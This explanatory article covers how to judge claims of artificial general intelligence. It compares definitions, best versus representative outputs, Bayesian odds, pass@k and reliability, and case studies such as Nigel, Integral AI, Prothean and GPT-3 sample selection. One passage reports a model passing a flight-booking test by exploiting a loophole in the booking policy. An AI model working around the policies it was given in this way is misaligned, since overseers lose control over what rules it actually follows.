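# Asking for an AI system's best output when judging claims of artificial general intelligence

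## What an AGI claim asserts and what different outputs can prove

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence whose abilities range about as widely as a person's, unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess. In the 1990s the idea belonged to a small and rather unfashionable group of researchers. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* traces how business leaders later took over the term and how its meaning shifted. An AGI claim is a statement that a particular system is AGI under some definition. Startups have made such claims about very modest products, and in September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested that AGI might have arrived with its model GPT-6 Astra.

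People who hear an AGI claim often ask for the best thing the system has produced, as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni did about a startup's program called Nigel. Ordinary software can match a small demonstration, so a small demonstration is little evidence of anything more. That reasoning holds up well, but even an excellent output bears on only part of what an AGI claim asserts, and which part depends on how AGI is defined.

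### Two definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), and the company's more recent statement of principles focuses less on AGI.

François Chollet and Mike Knoop's ARC Prize Foundation, which builds puzzle benchmarks for AI, uses a different definition. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system's "ability to acquire any skill a human can", provided the system acquires it as efficiently as a human does.

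OpenAI's definition is about work done, and the word "most" makes it a claim about a proportion. To support it, someone has to list the kinds of economically valuable work, measure how well people do each, and show that the system does better than they do on more than half. A system could be useless at a third of all jobs and still qualify. It could also have acquired its skill by any means, including years of training on exactly the jobs it does well.

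ARC Prize's definition concerns learning, and the word "any" makes it universal, so a single skill that people can learn and the system cannot disproves the claim. ARC Prize (2025) accordingly set the threshold for AGI at the point where no tasks remain that are easy for humans and hard for AI. No finite test can conclusively prove such a claim. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI even though it had outperformed the human baseline (the measured performance of people on the same tasks).

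ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* also argues against the economic definition, calling it "an incorrect measure of intelligence." It argues that with enough training data, developers can "buy" skill at a task, which hides how well the system copes with anything new. This is a fair objection if the question is about intelligence. It matters less to someone worried about unemployment, since a system can displace workers however it acquired its skill.

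Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests a stylised claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on skill acquisition, and it could not be judged under the economic ones because nobody had supplied evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well be out of date, but the finding that the definitions disagree is more durable. The paper traces much of this disagreement to definitions that don't specify which humans the systems are compared with, at which tasks, and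 under what conditions.

### Trivial, representative and best outputs

A demonstration is trivial if simple special-purpose software could produce the same behaviour, even if that behaviour looks clever. Musser gives the example of pocket calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Running a narrow baseline, meaning a special-purpose program, on the same task tests whether a demonstration is trivial. ARC Prize did something similar while building its games. It had a program press buttons at random for up to a million steps to make sure that luck alone never beat a level beyond the tutorial.

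A best output is the strongest of all a system's attempts, picked out afterwards. The attempt count is the number of tasks and tries behind the reported successes. Cherry-picking is showing selected successes without saying how they were chosen, so a best output reported with an accurate attempt count is not cherry-picked. A representative output consists of the results on tasks chosen by a fixed rule, with every attempt counted.

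One genuine success shows that a system can do a task. If a program has proved a theorem once, with no person supplying the idea and no copy of the proof in its training data, then it can prove that theorem, even if it fails on later attempts. Most arguments about a striking result are about whether the success was genuine in this sense.

One failure shows much less. Testers may have done a poor job of elicitation, which means using prompts, settings, tools and a computing budget to draw out what a system can do. There may have been a fault in the harness, the software that feeds the model its task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Or the task itself may be faulty. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that when a frontier model fails a task on all of a hundred tries, the task is usually broken. It also describes a flight-booking problem that Anthropic's model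 Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the booking policy, which got the customer a better result than the answer the test's designers expected.

This matters most for ARC Prize's definition, since one real inability would refute a claim made under it. A critic who finds a failure must still show that better elicitation would not remove it.

A single success, even a genuine one, doesn't establish breadth or reliability. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) offers a usable definition of breadth. It defines a system's generality as its expected score, between 0 and 1, on a task drawn from a given distribution, which is its average score over the range of tasks. A representative output estimates that average, whereas a best output gives the score on one task, and a flattering score, because somebody chose the task after seeing the results.

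The definition leaves open what goes into Q, and that choice changes what the average measures. An average weighted by the wages people earn for each task comes close to what OpenAI's charter is about, while an average over unfamiliar puzzles comes closer to ARC Prize's concern. Dhar and colleagues add that an average can hide where a system fails, since two systems with equal averages may differ completely, one failing on easy tasks and the other only on the hardest.

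### How far a demonstration should move the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on the weakness of trivial demonstrations. In its odds form it reads:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the system is an AGI ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that a startup has built an AGI are 1 to 1,000 before any demonstration. The startup then shows a program that has learned to dim the lights when its owner comes home. If an AGI would have a 99% chance of managing this and ordinary home-automation software a 90% chance, the demonstration is 1.1 times as likely with an AGI, and the odds rise to about 1 to 909. Ten such demonstrations would raise them only to about 1 to 386. Even that is generous, because it treats each demonstration as independent evidence, when a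 program that can dim the lights can probably lock the door as well.

Now suppose the startup shows behaviour that is 100 times more likely from an AGI than from anything else. The odds rise to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Even after such strong evidence, AGI is still the less likely explanation.

The hard part of the likelihood ratio to estimate is its denominator, the probability that a system that is not an AGI would produce the same output. "Not an AGI" covers every other kind of software, including very strong narrow programs. Brilliant chess is very hard for people, but it is weak evidence of AGI because chess engines play brilliantly and do nothing else. A demonstration can therefore impress an audience and still have a likelihood ratio near 1.

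The same arithmetic explains why it is useful to ask for the best output. Suppose a sceptic asks, and the startup again shows its system dimming the lights. The evidence is now that dimming the lights is the best the startup has to show, not just that the system can do it. A team with an AGI would be in that position perhaps 5% of the time, allowing for secrecy, while a team without one might be in it half the time. The ratio is now 0.1, and the odds fall to 1 to 10,000. These percentages are guesses too, but the direction of the change does not depend much on them.

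### What repeated tries do to a success

Let p be the probability that a system succeeds on one try, and k the number of tries. If the tries are independent and p stays the same throughout, then

probability of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

probability of success in all k tries = p^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the first formula gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. With p = 0.9 and k = 10, the second gives a 35% chance that all ten tries succeed. Engineers write these two quantities as pass@k and pass^k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats pass@k as a measure of capability and pass^k as a measure of reliability.

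Pass@k somewhat overstates capability, because repeated attempts can produce a success by chance. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) illustrates this with a fair six-sided die, which lands on six at least once in ten rolls about 84% of the time.

By Bayes' rule, how strongly a success supports an AGI claim depends on how many attempts the developers made. Suppose an AGI would always complete a task that ordinary software completes by luck once in a hundred tries. A success on a single try has a likelihood ratio of 100, which raises odds of 1 to 1,000 to about 1 to 10. But if the developers ran the program 100 times and showed one success, ordinary software would have succeeded at least once with probability 63%. The same output then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which raises the odds to only roughly 1 to 630.

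The same formulas apply to failures. A system with p = 0.1 fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so a system that fails ten times could quite possibly still have a modest ability. Thirty failures in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so after thirty a tester can say with some confidence that p is below 0.1, at least with that elicitation method.

The formulas assume that tries are independent and that p is constant, which is often false. Tries by the same model share the same training and misunderstandings, and tasks differ in difficulty. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and checked the final state of the company's records. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of tries. Using that average as p in p^k, with k = 20, gives about 0.002%,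 but the model succeeded on all 20 tries for 46.89% of the tasks. On the other tasks, it succeeded in only about a fifth of tries. The formula therefore has to be applied to each task separately rather than to the overall average, or the successes can simply be counted.

The Chinese model Kimi-K3 had almost the same average in that experiment, 57.37%. It solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time. Kimi-K3 would look nearly perfect to someone who saw only its best try on each task, but anyone who needed refunds to go through every time would much prefer Astra.

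Reliability therefore needs its own measurement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of its consistency metrics averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the system's success rate on a task. The value for a task is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A system that fails every task every time would get a perfect score, which is a reason to report the success rate alongside this metric.

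### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists distinguished a person's best performance from their usual performance long before anyone tested language models. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) credits the distinction to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who in 1949 and 1960 separated tests of maximum performance from tests of typical performance. An intelligence test measures maximum performance, because it asks people to do as well as they can. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes Cronbach's description of typical performance as "not what the person can do but what he does".

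In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the idea to job performance. Workers show maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to try their hardest, and work for a period short enough to keep up the effort. Typical performance is what they do over the long run when nobody is obviously watching. The three researchers regarded these as ends of a continuum. *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, a meta-analysis, found only a moderate correlation of .42 between them.

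In the theory, motivation explains the difference between typical and maximum performance. In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson had 138 students look up prices on hardware retailers' websites. Under maximum conditions, the students put in more effort, and their knowledge and skill correlated more strongly with their results. For an AI system, the closest counterpart to effort is probably elicitation. A tester who supplies good prompts, proper tools and a large computing budget removes most of the reasons for a poor result other than lack of ability. A customer who types one hurried line sees something closer to typical performance.

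Maximum performance is different from best output. Klehe and Latham measured maximum performance by averaging peers' ratings of each student's teamwork during a five-day period, and they criticize earlier studies for using the highest value that people reached under typical conditions. By that standard, picking the best of a thousand ordinary samples does not test an AI system's maximum performance. Giving the system a fixed set of tasks under strong elicitation and counting every attempt would.

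An AGI claim under OpenAI's definition is a claim about typical performance, because work goes on day after day and a "highly autonomous" system has nobody to pick the one good draft out of ten. Work that is easy to check is an exception. If a computer can verify a proof or run a program's tests automatically, the system can discard its own failures, and one success in fifty tries may be worth what all fifty cost.

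ARC Prize's definition concerns what a system can do, so testing a claim against it means measuring the system's maximum performance, with good elicitation, on every skill that people can acquire. A best output shows this for only one skill. The number of attempts also matters because the definition includes efficiency. A system that needed a thousand tries to learn what a person learns in three would not meet the definition, even though it had acquired the skill.

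## Nigel, Integral AI and Prothean: AGI claims resting on small or uncheckable demonstrations

In August 2016 Kimera Systems, a startup in Portland, Oregon, gave a group of testers a phone assistant called Nigel, which it described as artificial general intelligence. The company offered two demonstrations.

Kimera Systems' *Nigel Artificial Intelligence Learns Common Sense via Observation* reports that the company told its testers to go to the movies with Nigel running on their phones. Nigel detected that people silenced their phones there, then began dimming screens and silencing phones automatically when people walked in. Kimera presented this as machine common sense, arriving decades before many experts expected it.

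The other took place at a meeting. The technology news site GeekWire reported that Kimera had installed Nigel on the phones of everyone due to attend. One person was late and texted a colleague, "Is everyone there?" The colleague didn't see the message, but Nigel checked the other attendees' locations and calendars and replied, "Everyone is here except you."

GeekWire asked Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, for an opinion. He replied by email with two questions: "What can 'Nigel' actually do?" and "How do we evaluate it?"

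### What it takes to silence a phone

A few lines of code would produce the cinema behaviour:

```
when the phone enters a place:
    kind = the map's label for that place     (for example, "cinema")
    if visits[kind] >= 20 and silenced[kind] / visits[kind] > 0.8:
        silence the ringer and dim the screen

when the phone leaves:
    add 1 to visits[kind]
    if the owner silenced the phone, add 1 to silenced[kind]
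```

A program like this counts how often people silence their phones in each kind of place and copies them once the habit looks settled, without any concept of what a film is.

Kimera insisted that Nigel contained no code for particular uses. That may well be true, but it does little to support the company's AGI claim, because the rule above doesn't mention cinemas either, except in the comment. The same rule would learn to silence phones in libraries if the testers went there. They went to cinemas because Kimera sent them, so the company chose what Nigel would learn.

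A year later Kimera Systems (2017) added that Nigel had needed only three days of observation and now silenced phones in any cinema in the world. A program that knew only the coordinates of some cinemas in Portland could not recognise one in Amsterdam, so Nigel must have got the category "cinema" from somewhere, most likely a map service. With that label, it could silence phones in other cinemas without learning anything more, so its worldwide use does not demonstrate transfer from one setting to another.

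The meeting reply needs a slightly longer rule. If someone asks by message who has arrived, and the calendar shows a meeting now, the program compares each invited person's location with the venue and names whoever is missing. It needs to interpret language only to connect the question with the meeting. Success with one wording doesn't show that Nigel would have understood "Am I the last one?" Kimera's chief executive, Mounir Shita, pointed out that Apple's assistant Siri could not answer such a question. But Siri lacked the locations of everyone at the meeting, which Nigel had because Kimera had installed it on all their phones.

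Etzioni's second question was probably more damaging. Kimera's two releases don't give the number of testers or cinema visits, or how often Nigel silenced a phone whose owner was waiting for a call.

In a way, Kimera did eventually answer the first question. Its 2017 release lists what Nigel had achieved in almost a year of testing, and presumably the company picked the best it had. The list still includes the cinema and the meeting. It adds that Nigel suggested lunch places that suited a user's diet, and blocked a user's calls during dinner with his wife unless the babysitter was ringing. The babysitter example is the same rule as the cinema one, with the caller's name also counted.

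To its credit, Kimera's release also predicted that within twelve months Nigel would read and write at elementary-school level and develop a general understanding of cause and effect. Thirteen months later, a supporter's post called *Kimera Systems* still described the cinema test, along with a sale of digital tokens to fund a worldwide launch in 2019. There is no sign that the launch took place. The financial directory Zonebourse lists Shita's job at Kimera as a former position. LaunchVic's *Kimera Systems*, an entry in an Australian startup database, records $530,000 of early funding and describes kimera.ai as a business renting out AI photo booths, though the database may have merged two unrelated companies.

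### Integral AI and the warehouse puzzle

Integral AI, a startup in Tokyo and Silicon Valley led by the former Google researcher Jad Tarifi, announced "the world's first AGI-capable model" in December 2025. Unlike Kimera, it said what it meant. Integral AI set three criteria:

- The system teaches itself entirely new skills in unfamiliar domains, without existing datasets or human help.
- It learns without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects.
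- Learning a skill costs it no more energy than the same skill costs a human.

These criteria are better than most because someone could measure each of them. The third is also very demanding. A person runs on roughly 100 watts, so someone who spends ten hours learning a puzzle uses about one kilowatt-hour. A single data-centre chip drawing 700 watts uses that much in under an hour and a half. A company that met this criterion could publish a remarkable energy figure, but Integral AI's release contains no numbers.

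The criteria are weaker on breadth. They don't say how many skills a system must learn or who picks them, so a system that taught itself one new skill might satisfy them all. The phrase "AGI-capable" is also weak because it describes what a model might become, so no current failure can count against the claim.

The release cites as evidence robots that "were observed acquiring new skills" in real surroundings without supervision. It doesn't name the skills or give the number of attempts the robots needed. An earlier announcement, *Integral AI Unveils Genesis* (2025), listed skills that the company's platform had mastered by that February, such as pouring liquids, scooping powder and handling wires. But the platform could learn either from human guidance or by its own trials, and the list doesn't show which method it used for each skill. The same announcement mentions a planning project for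 the carmaker Honda's research arm, so the project was about ten months old when Integral AI made its AGI claim.

The most specific evidence is second-hand. RoboHorizon's *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'*, an article on a small trade site, reports Tarifi's claim that the model mastered the puzzle game Sokoban from a blank slate, learning both the rules and a professional-level strategy by playing.

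In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. The game requires planning, so it is reasonable to be impressed by a program that plays it well. Sokoban is also an unusually good game for testing a narrow baseline, because researchers have been building programs to play it for years.

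Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained several neural networks on randomly generated levels with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. The networks learned by trying moves and receiving rewards, without being told the rules. The best network, DRC, had no built-in machinery for planning. It solved 80% of unseen levels after 20 million moves of practice and 99% after a billion.

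*Learning Discrete World Models for Heuristic Search* (Agostinelli and Soltani, 2024) came closer still to what Tarifi described. Its program, DeepCubeAI, learned from small pictures of 300,000 random moves to predict what each move would do. It then practised inside its own simulation of the game, and at test time it searched ahead for a solution. It solved all 1,000 test levels with the search and 41.9% without it.

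The table compares these programs with some others. The figures for DeepCubeAI and LAMA come from Agostinelli and Soltani's paper, and the rest come from the paper by Guez and colleagues.

| Program | How it works | Moves of experience in the real game | Test levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Recurrent network, learns by trial and error | 1 billion | 99% |
| ResNet | Standard image-recognition network, same training | 1 billion | 96% |
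| CNN | Simpler image-recognition network, same training | 1 billion | 92% |
| I2A | Network designed to imagine the results of its moves | 1 billion | 84% |
| DeepCubeAI | Learns the rules from pictures, then searches | 300,000 | 100% |
| LAMA | General planning software that starts with the rules | none | 100% |

I2A's original developers had reported 90%, and Guez and colleagues attributed the gap to differences in training. Either way, programs that nobody considers AGI had learned to solve Sokoban from scratch years before Integral AI's announcement, so by the reasoning of the Bayes example in the previous section, the demonstration has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Researchers now use the game mostly because it is small and convenient. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) used it to compare network architectures in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, and their recurrent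 networks reached roughly their best performance with only two to four layers.

Other programs had also learned harder tasks from scratch. Scientific American describes Dreamer, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft purely by exploring. Collecting diamonds takes a long sequence of steps, and earlier attempts had relied on videos of people playing or on researchers leading the system through the steps.

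Tarifi's phrase "professional-level" could still have described a new result. Random four-box levels are much easier than the puzzles enthusiasts design. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tested a trained DRC network on collections of human-made levels, and it solved none of the levels in some collections, which the researchers also found hard. A program that had taught itself to solve such levels would have beaten the narrow baseline in the table. To show this, Integral AI would have had to say which levels its model solved.

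It does not appear to have done so in the year since. RoboHorizon noted at the time that the results came from the company's own closed test environment and that no outside scientists had verified them. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov (2025), in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, calls the claim credible and says the model plans, acts, generates its own training data and "dreams" to consolidate its memories. That may be an accurate description of how the system is supposed to learn, but the page, last updated in July 2026, gives no measurement of how well it learns.

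### Prothean and the 400 tasks

Prothean Systems announced that it had gone beyond AGI and that its system had solved all 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in 0.887 seconds. ARC-AGI-2 is one of ARC Prize's puzzle benchmarks. Each task shows a few coloured grids before and after some unstated change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The software engineer Kyle Kingsbury reviewed Prothean's posts, website and public code. He first noted that ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, so there is no set of 400 to solve. Prothean also wrongly said that the benchmark came with no training data. It invited researchers to check the result, but it had not published the code they were supposed to run, and its link to the tasks was broken.

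The figure may come from the benchmark's predecessor. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* says that the original version had 400 training tasks and 400 evaluation tasks, and Prothean's dead link pointed towards the original version's repository. The figure may also come from the 400 people ARC Prize tested to check that humans could solve the new tasks.

Even a perfect score on the real public tasks would have been weak evidence, because a program could look up the published answers in well under a second. ARC Prize therefore keeps some tasks private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a fully private set of 120 tasks used to score final competition entries, and says that ARC Prize reports record scores only on tasks it hasn't released to the public.

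Kingsbury then read the code behind the demonstrations on Prothean's website. The company advertised a compression system with nine stages, including "neural synthesis", but the demonstration made one call to a free library based on an algorithm from 1984. The "integrity firewall" was a handful of text patterns for detecting data such as email addresses and card numbers. The company also promised on the site that nothing left the user's device, yet typing a question sent two queries to Wikipedia and ten messages to an online database.

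The clearest case is a feature for finding the conceptual link between two ideas. The code adds up the number of letters in the two words, takes the last digit of the total and divides it by ten to get their similarity. "Cat" and "dog" score 0.6, and so do "tax" and "jam". The code then takes the connecting concepts from the top of a fixed list that begins "system", "design", "architecture".

Prothean's white paper also defines a "transcendence score". It takes a weighted average of four qualities, multiplies it by the golden ratio (about 1.618) and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Kingsbury objected that the score wraps round to zero as a system improves. A system averaging 0.61 scores 0.987, but if it improves to 0.62, its score drops to 0.003. A system that is perfect on all four qualities scores 0.618.

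None of this tests the benchmark claim directly, since a company with a crude website could still have a brilliant system. But Prothean chose these demonstrations to represent its work, and they do not function as labeled. Kingsbury concluded from the style of the prose and the history of the code that language models had produced most of the material, and warned that chatbots can persuade people, including experts, that they have made a breakthrough.

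Even if everything Kimera said about the cinema was true, it gave no reason to think that Nigel was an AGI. Prothean's claim was different, because a system that really solved unseen ARC-AGI-2 tasks in a couple of milliseconds each would have been extraordinary. The claimed score is still higher than the one OpenAI's GPT-6.2 achieved in November 2026, which ARC Prize's *Results* gives as 95.8%. But Prothean gave the public only an announcement of a score, which anyone can make. Asking for the best output doesn't help with a claim like this, because the claimant has already supplied an impressive one. It is more useful to ask for a run on hidden tasks, with somebody else holding the answers.

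### The infant defence

Kimera and Integral AI could both tell anyone who found their demonstrations slight that their systems were still young. Kimera said that Nigel was "still at the baby stage", and Integral AI called its model "still in its infancy". A human baby can't do skilled work either, but it has a mind that will later learn chemistry. A young general learner might also do only simple things, and a sceptic who demanded its best output would then wrongly dismiss it.

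Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) offer a respectable theory behind this in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* They argue that researchers struggle to find good tests for a half-built AGI because of "tricky cognitive synergy". Roughly, the parts of a general intelligence are useful mainly in combination, so a system with most of the parts might still perform badly and lose to a narrow program built for the test. If they are right, we should expect poor results from a project that is close to success.

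One should also expect small demonstrations from a project that is nowhere near AGI. The defence is a reason not to treat a small demonstration as refuting an AGI claim, but it isn't a reason to believe the claim.

The defence also works only under some definitions of AGI. OpenAI's definition is about work done, so a baby AGI is not yet an AGI, however promising it is. The defence is stronger under ARC Prize's definition, which is about acquiring skills. But the claimant is then saying that the system learns well, so a sceptic can ask to see its best learning instead of its best performance.

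A system's learning can be measured even while it still performs poorly. Guez and colleagues tested planning similarly. They disregarded their network's internal workings and tested whether it could handle new layouts, learn from a small set of levels, and do better with extra computing time. For a supposed AGI in its infancy, evaluators should measure the data and time it used to learn, and how well that learning transfers to tasks that other people choose.

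Data comes first because almost any program can learn Sokoban with enough of it. At one move a second, DRC's billion moves would take a person about 32 years. DeepCubeAI's 300,000 would take three and a half days, although it also practised on about ten billion positions in its own simulation, which matter too when measuring energy use. A person picks up the rules in a few minutes. If Integral AI had reported that its model needed 2,000 moves on levels picked by an outsider, that figure would have been more informative than the rest of its announcement. ARC Prize already counts actions in its game benchmark. In its account of GPT-6 Astra, it explains that this shows how much experience a system needed, which counting only completed levels would not.

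Shita called Nigel "an exceptionally fast learner", but the three days it took are easy to misread, because how quickly a system learns depends on how much it has left to learn. Suppose Nigel could already tell 50 kinds of place apart and change four settings on a phone. It would then have only 200 possible habits to choose from, and eight well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one. A program with so few options would learn fast whether or not there was anything general about it.

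Transfer matters most, and a claimant's own choice of task is most misleading when testing it. The study that tried DRC on human-made levels also built a family of levels in which the player pushes boxes through zig-zag lanes. DRC solved these levels up to a fifteen-by-fifteen grid with five lanes. On larger ones it pushed boxes through some of the lanes and then got lost, although these levels required no new ideas. If its developers had shown only the levels it trained on, it would have seemed to have mastered the game. Kimera said that Nigel could apply what it learned in one domain to any other, but its examples all concerned phone settings, text messages and restaurants. Someone outside the company should have chosen the next domain to test.

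The ability to learn may also mature, so a young AGI might learn slowly and apply little of what it learns to new tasks, just as human babies take about a year to say a first word. But outsiders can't distinguish such a system from one that will never perform or learn well. Its developers may have good reasons to keep working on it, but they have no grounds yet for telling anyone else that it is an AGI. They can still predict what the system will be able to do in a year, as Kimera did in 2017, as long as someone later checks the prediction.

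## Selected samples from GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI's language models of 2019 to 2023 raised the opposite problem from Nigel. No simple program could match their best outputs, but people had selected those outputs, and readers often couldn't tell how many others had been discarded. These models are now obsolete. Current ones prove new theorems and carry out long programming jobs, so the blunders below aren't evidence about today's AI, though people still argue about samples in much the same way.

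### Ten tries for a unicorn

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given some starting text, called a prompt, it wrote a continuation. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model with eight samples. In the most famous, the prompt was two human-written sentences about scientists discovering English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued with a news report that quoted an evolutionary biologist called Jorge Pérez.

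OpenAI said the unicorn story took ten tries. Three other samples came from the first try, while a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each. The eight samples took 70 tries in total. OpenAI added that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and could do badly on technical ones.

OpenAI was unusually candid in giving these labels, but they count only the tries for each prompt, and nobody outside the company knows how many prompts it tried and dropped. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote as "some meta-cherry-picking". In May 2019 it also released about 250,000 outputs for each version and setting of the model, so anyone could see its typical output. The company hasn't always disclosed as much since. In 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a short story by a new model and included the prompt but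 not the number of tries. Zvi Mowshowitz's *They Took MY Job?* reproduces the post.

Even the best of ten tries gave the unicorns four horns. It was still far beyond any narrow baseline. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who writes as Gwern and generated a great deal of poetry with these models, estimated that a Markov chain might need millions of samples to produce one coherent page. (A Markov chain is a simple program that picks each word according to which words usually follow the last few.)

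### The dispute over GPT-3

GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was over a hundred times larger. Gwern compared the two by how many samples he had to read to find one worth showing. For one project, he had read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems for each one he kept. With GPT-3 and a good prompt, he needed to read only three to five.

He also argued that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, because a failure may be due to the prompt or the settings. He wrote that "the question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works." He compared careless testers to a psychologist who gives an IQ test to a child who dislikes him and then takes the score seriously. Results on a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences strongly supported this view. GPT-3 had scored below chance in OpenAI's paper, and better prompts raised the score to over 70%.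 Sabeti's *GPT-3* (2020) makes the same argument about failures and illustrates it with story openings from four slightly different prompts, each run five times.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they published six of the model's failures and concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

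They also put the full record of 157 tests online. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, by Marcus and Davis, counts 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Nearly all the prompts were run at two temperature settings. At 0, GPT-3 always gives the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability. Summers-Stay preferred 0.7, which adds some randomness to the choice of words. The table shows the results for five of the six published examples.

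| Prompt | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| You add grape juice to cranberry juice and drink it | You die (published) | Your brother looks alarmed; marked as a failure |
| A dining table is wider than the doorway | You saw the door in half (published) | You take the table apart; success |
| A lawyer's suit is stained but a bathing suit is clean | The lawyer wears the bathing suit to court (published) | Same; failure |
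| You stir lemonade with a cigarette | The butt gets stuck in the glass; success | The text wanders off to a cremation company (published) |
| Penny advises Janet against buying Jack a top | The conversation goes in circles (published) | Janet threatens to take away the top he has; failure |

At the other setting, GPT-3 had responded acceptably to two of the prompts published as failures, but readers of the article would learn this only by following the link to the full record. A single try at 0.7 is also weak evidence either way.

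The selection had started even earlier, when Marcus and Davis tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game running on a version of GPT-3. They discarded the questions it answered sensibly and kept no record of them, which they said made their totals "essentially meaningless." Some of their marking was also harsh. In one prompt, a diner tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. They failed GPT-3 for having the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, on the grounds that nobody does that in a restaurant.

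Both sides used the grape juice question as their main example. Marcus and Davis reported that GPT-3 answered it correctly when they explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others safe, and then offered "dangerous" and "safe" as the two possible answers. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the model. The successful rewording is also weak evidence that GPT-3 knew the answer, because a random choice between the two options would have given the correct one, "safe", half the time.

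Gwern's test needs a limit for the same reason. With enough prompts, one will succeed by luck, and a sufficiently helpful prompt may give the answer away. A tester can address both problems by settling on a prompt and then trying it on new questions. The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can also be better evidence that it lacks an ability than a run of bad samples. When Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones), the probabilities it assigned to the two answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he supplied, so bad luck in sampling could not explain the failure.

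Earlier tests had similar results. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes a foot has, and it answered two. It also correctly answered four out of five questions about which of two objects is heavier, but said a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Gwern replied that a prompt can instruct the model not to answer nonsense questions. That would show that GPT-3 could recognise such questions, but a person doesn't need the instruction.

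Enthusiasts selected their samples at least as heavily. In *The Generative Age*, Sabeti includes an imaginary interview with Marcus Aurelius and says he picked the best responses, but not how many he chose from. The online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes how users fooled themselves by retrying until they liked the result, trimming off the rambling end, and sharing only the transcripts that came out well. One participant thought such posts misled even readers who knew about the selection, because being told that 70% of the answers were stupid isn't the same as reading them. Another replied that bad prompts were far more misleading, because they could make a routine result practically impossible, while selection might make a one-in-a-hundred result look routine.

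### How much the person contributes

Someone who picks the best of ten samples has added some judgement of their own to the output. Information theory puts a ceiling on how much. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and

information added by choosing one of N outputs ≤ log2(N) bits

The unicorn story was picked from ten samples (N = 10), so the person choosing added at most about 3.3 bits, and less if several of the ten would have done equally well. By this measure, Gwern added up to 6.6 bits by picking one of a hundred GPT-2 poems, and up to 2.3 bits by picking one of five GPT-3 poems.

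Whether 3.3 bits is a lot depends on the task. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a page carries well over a thousand bits. Choosing from ten drafts can turn a passable page into a good one, but it can't turn gibberish into a news report about unicorns. But the right answer to a yes-or-no question is worth only one bit. If a model answers "yes" and then "no", and a person who knows the answer shows only the correct one, the person has supplied the whole answer.

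It also matters who chooses the samples. GPT-3's interface had a "best of" option, which generated several completions and returned the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. A developer who always uses such a rule can fairly count it as part of the system.

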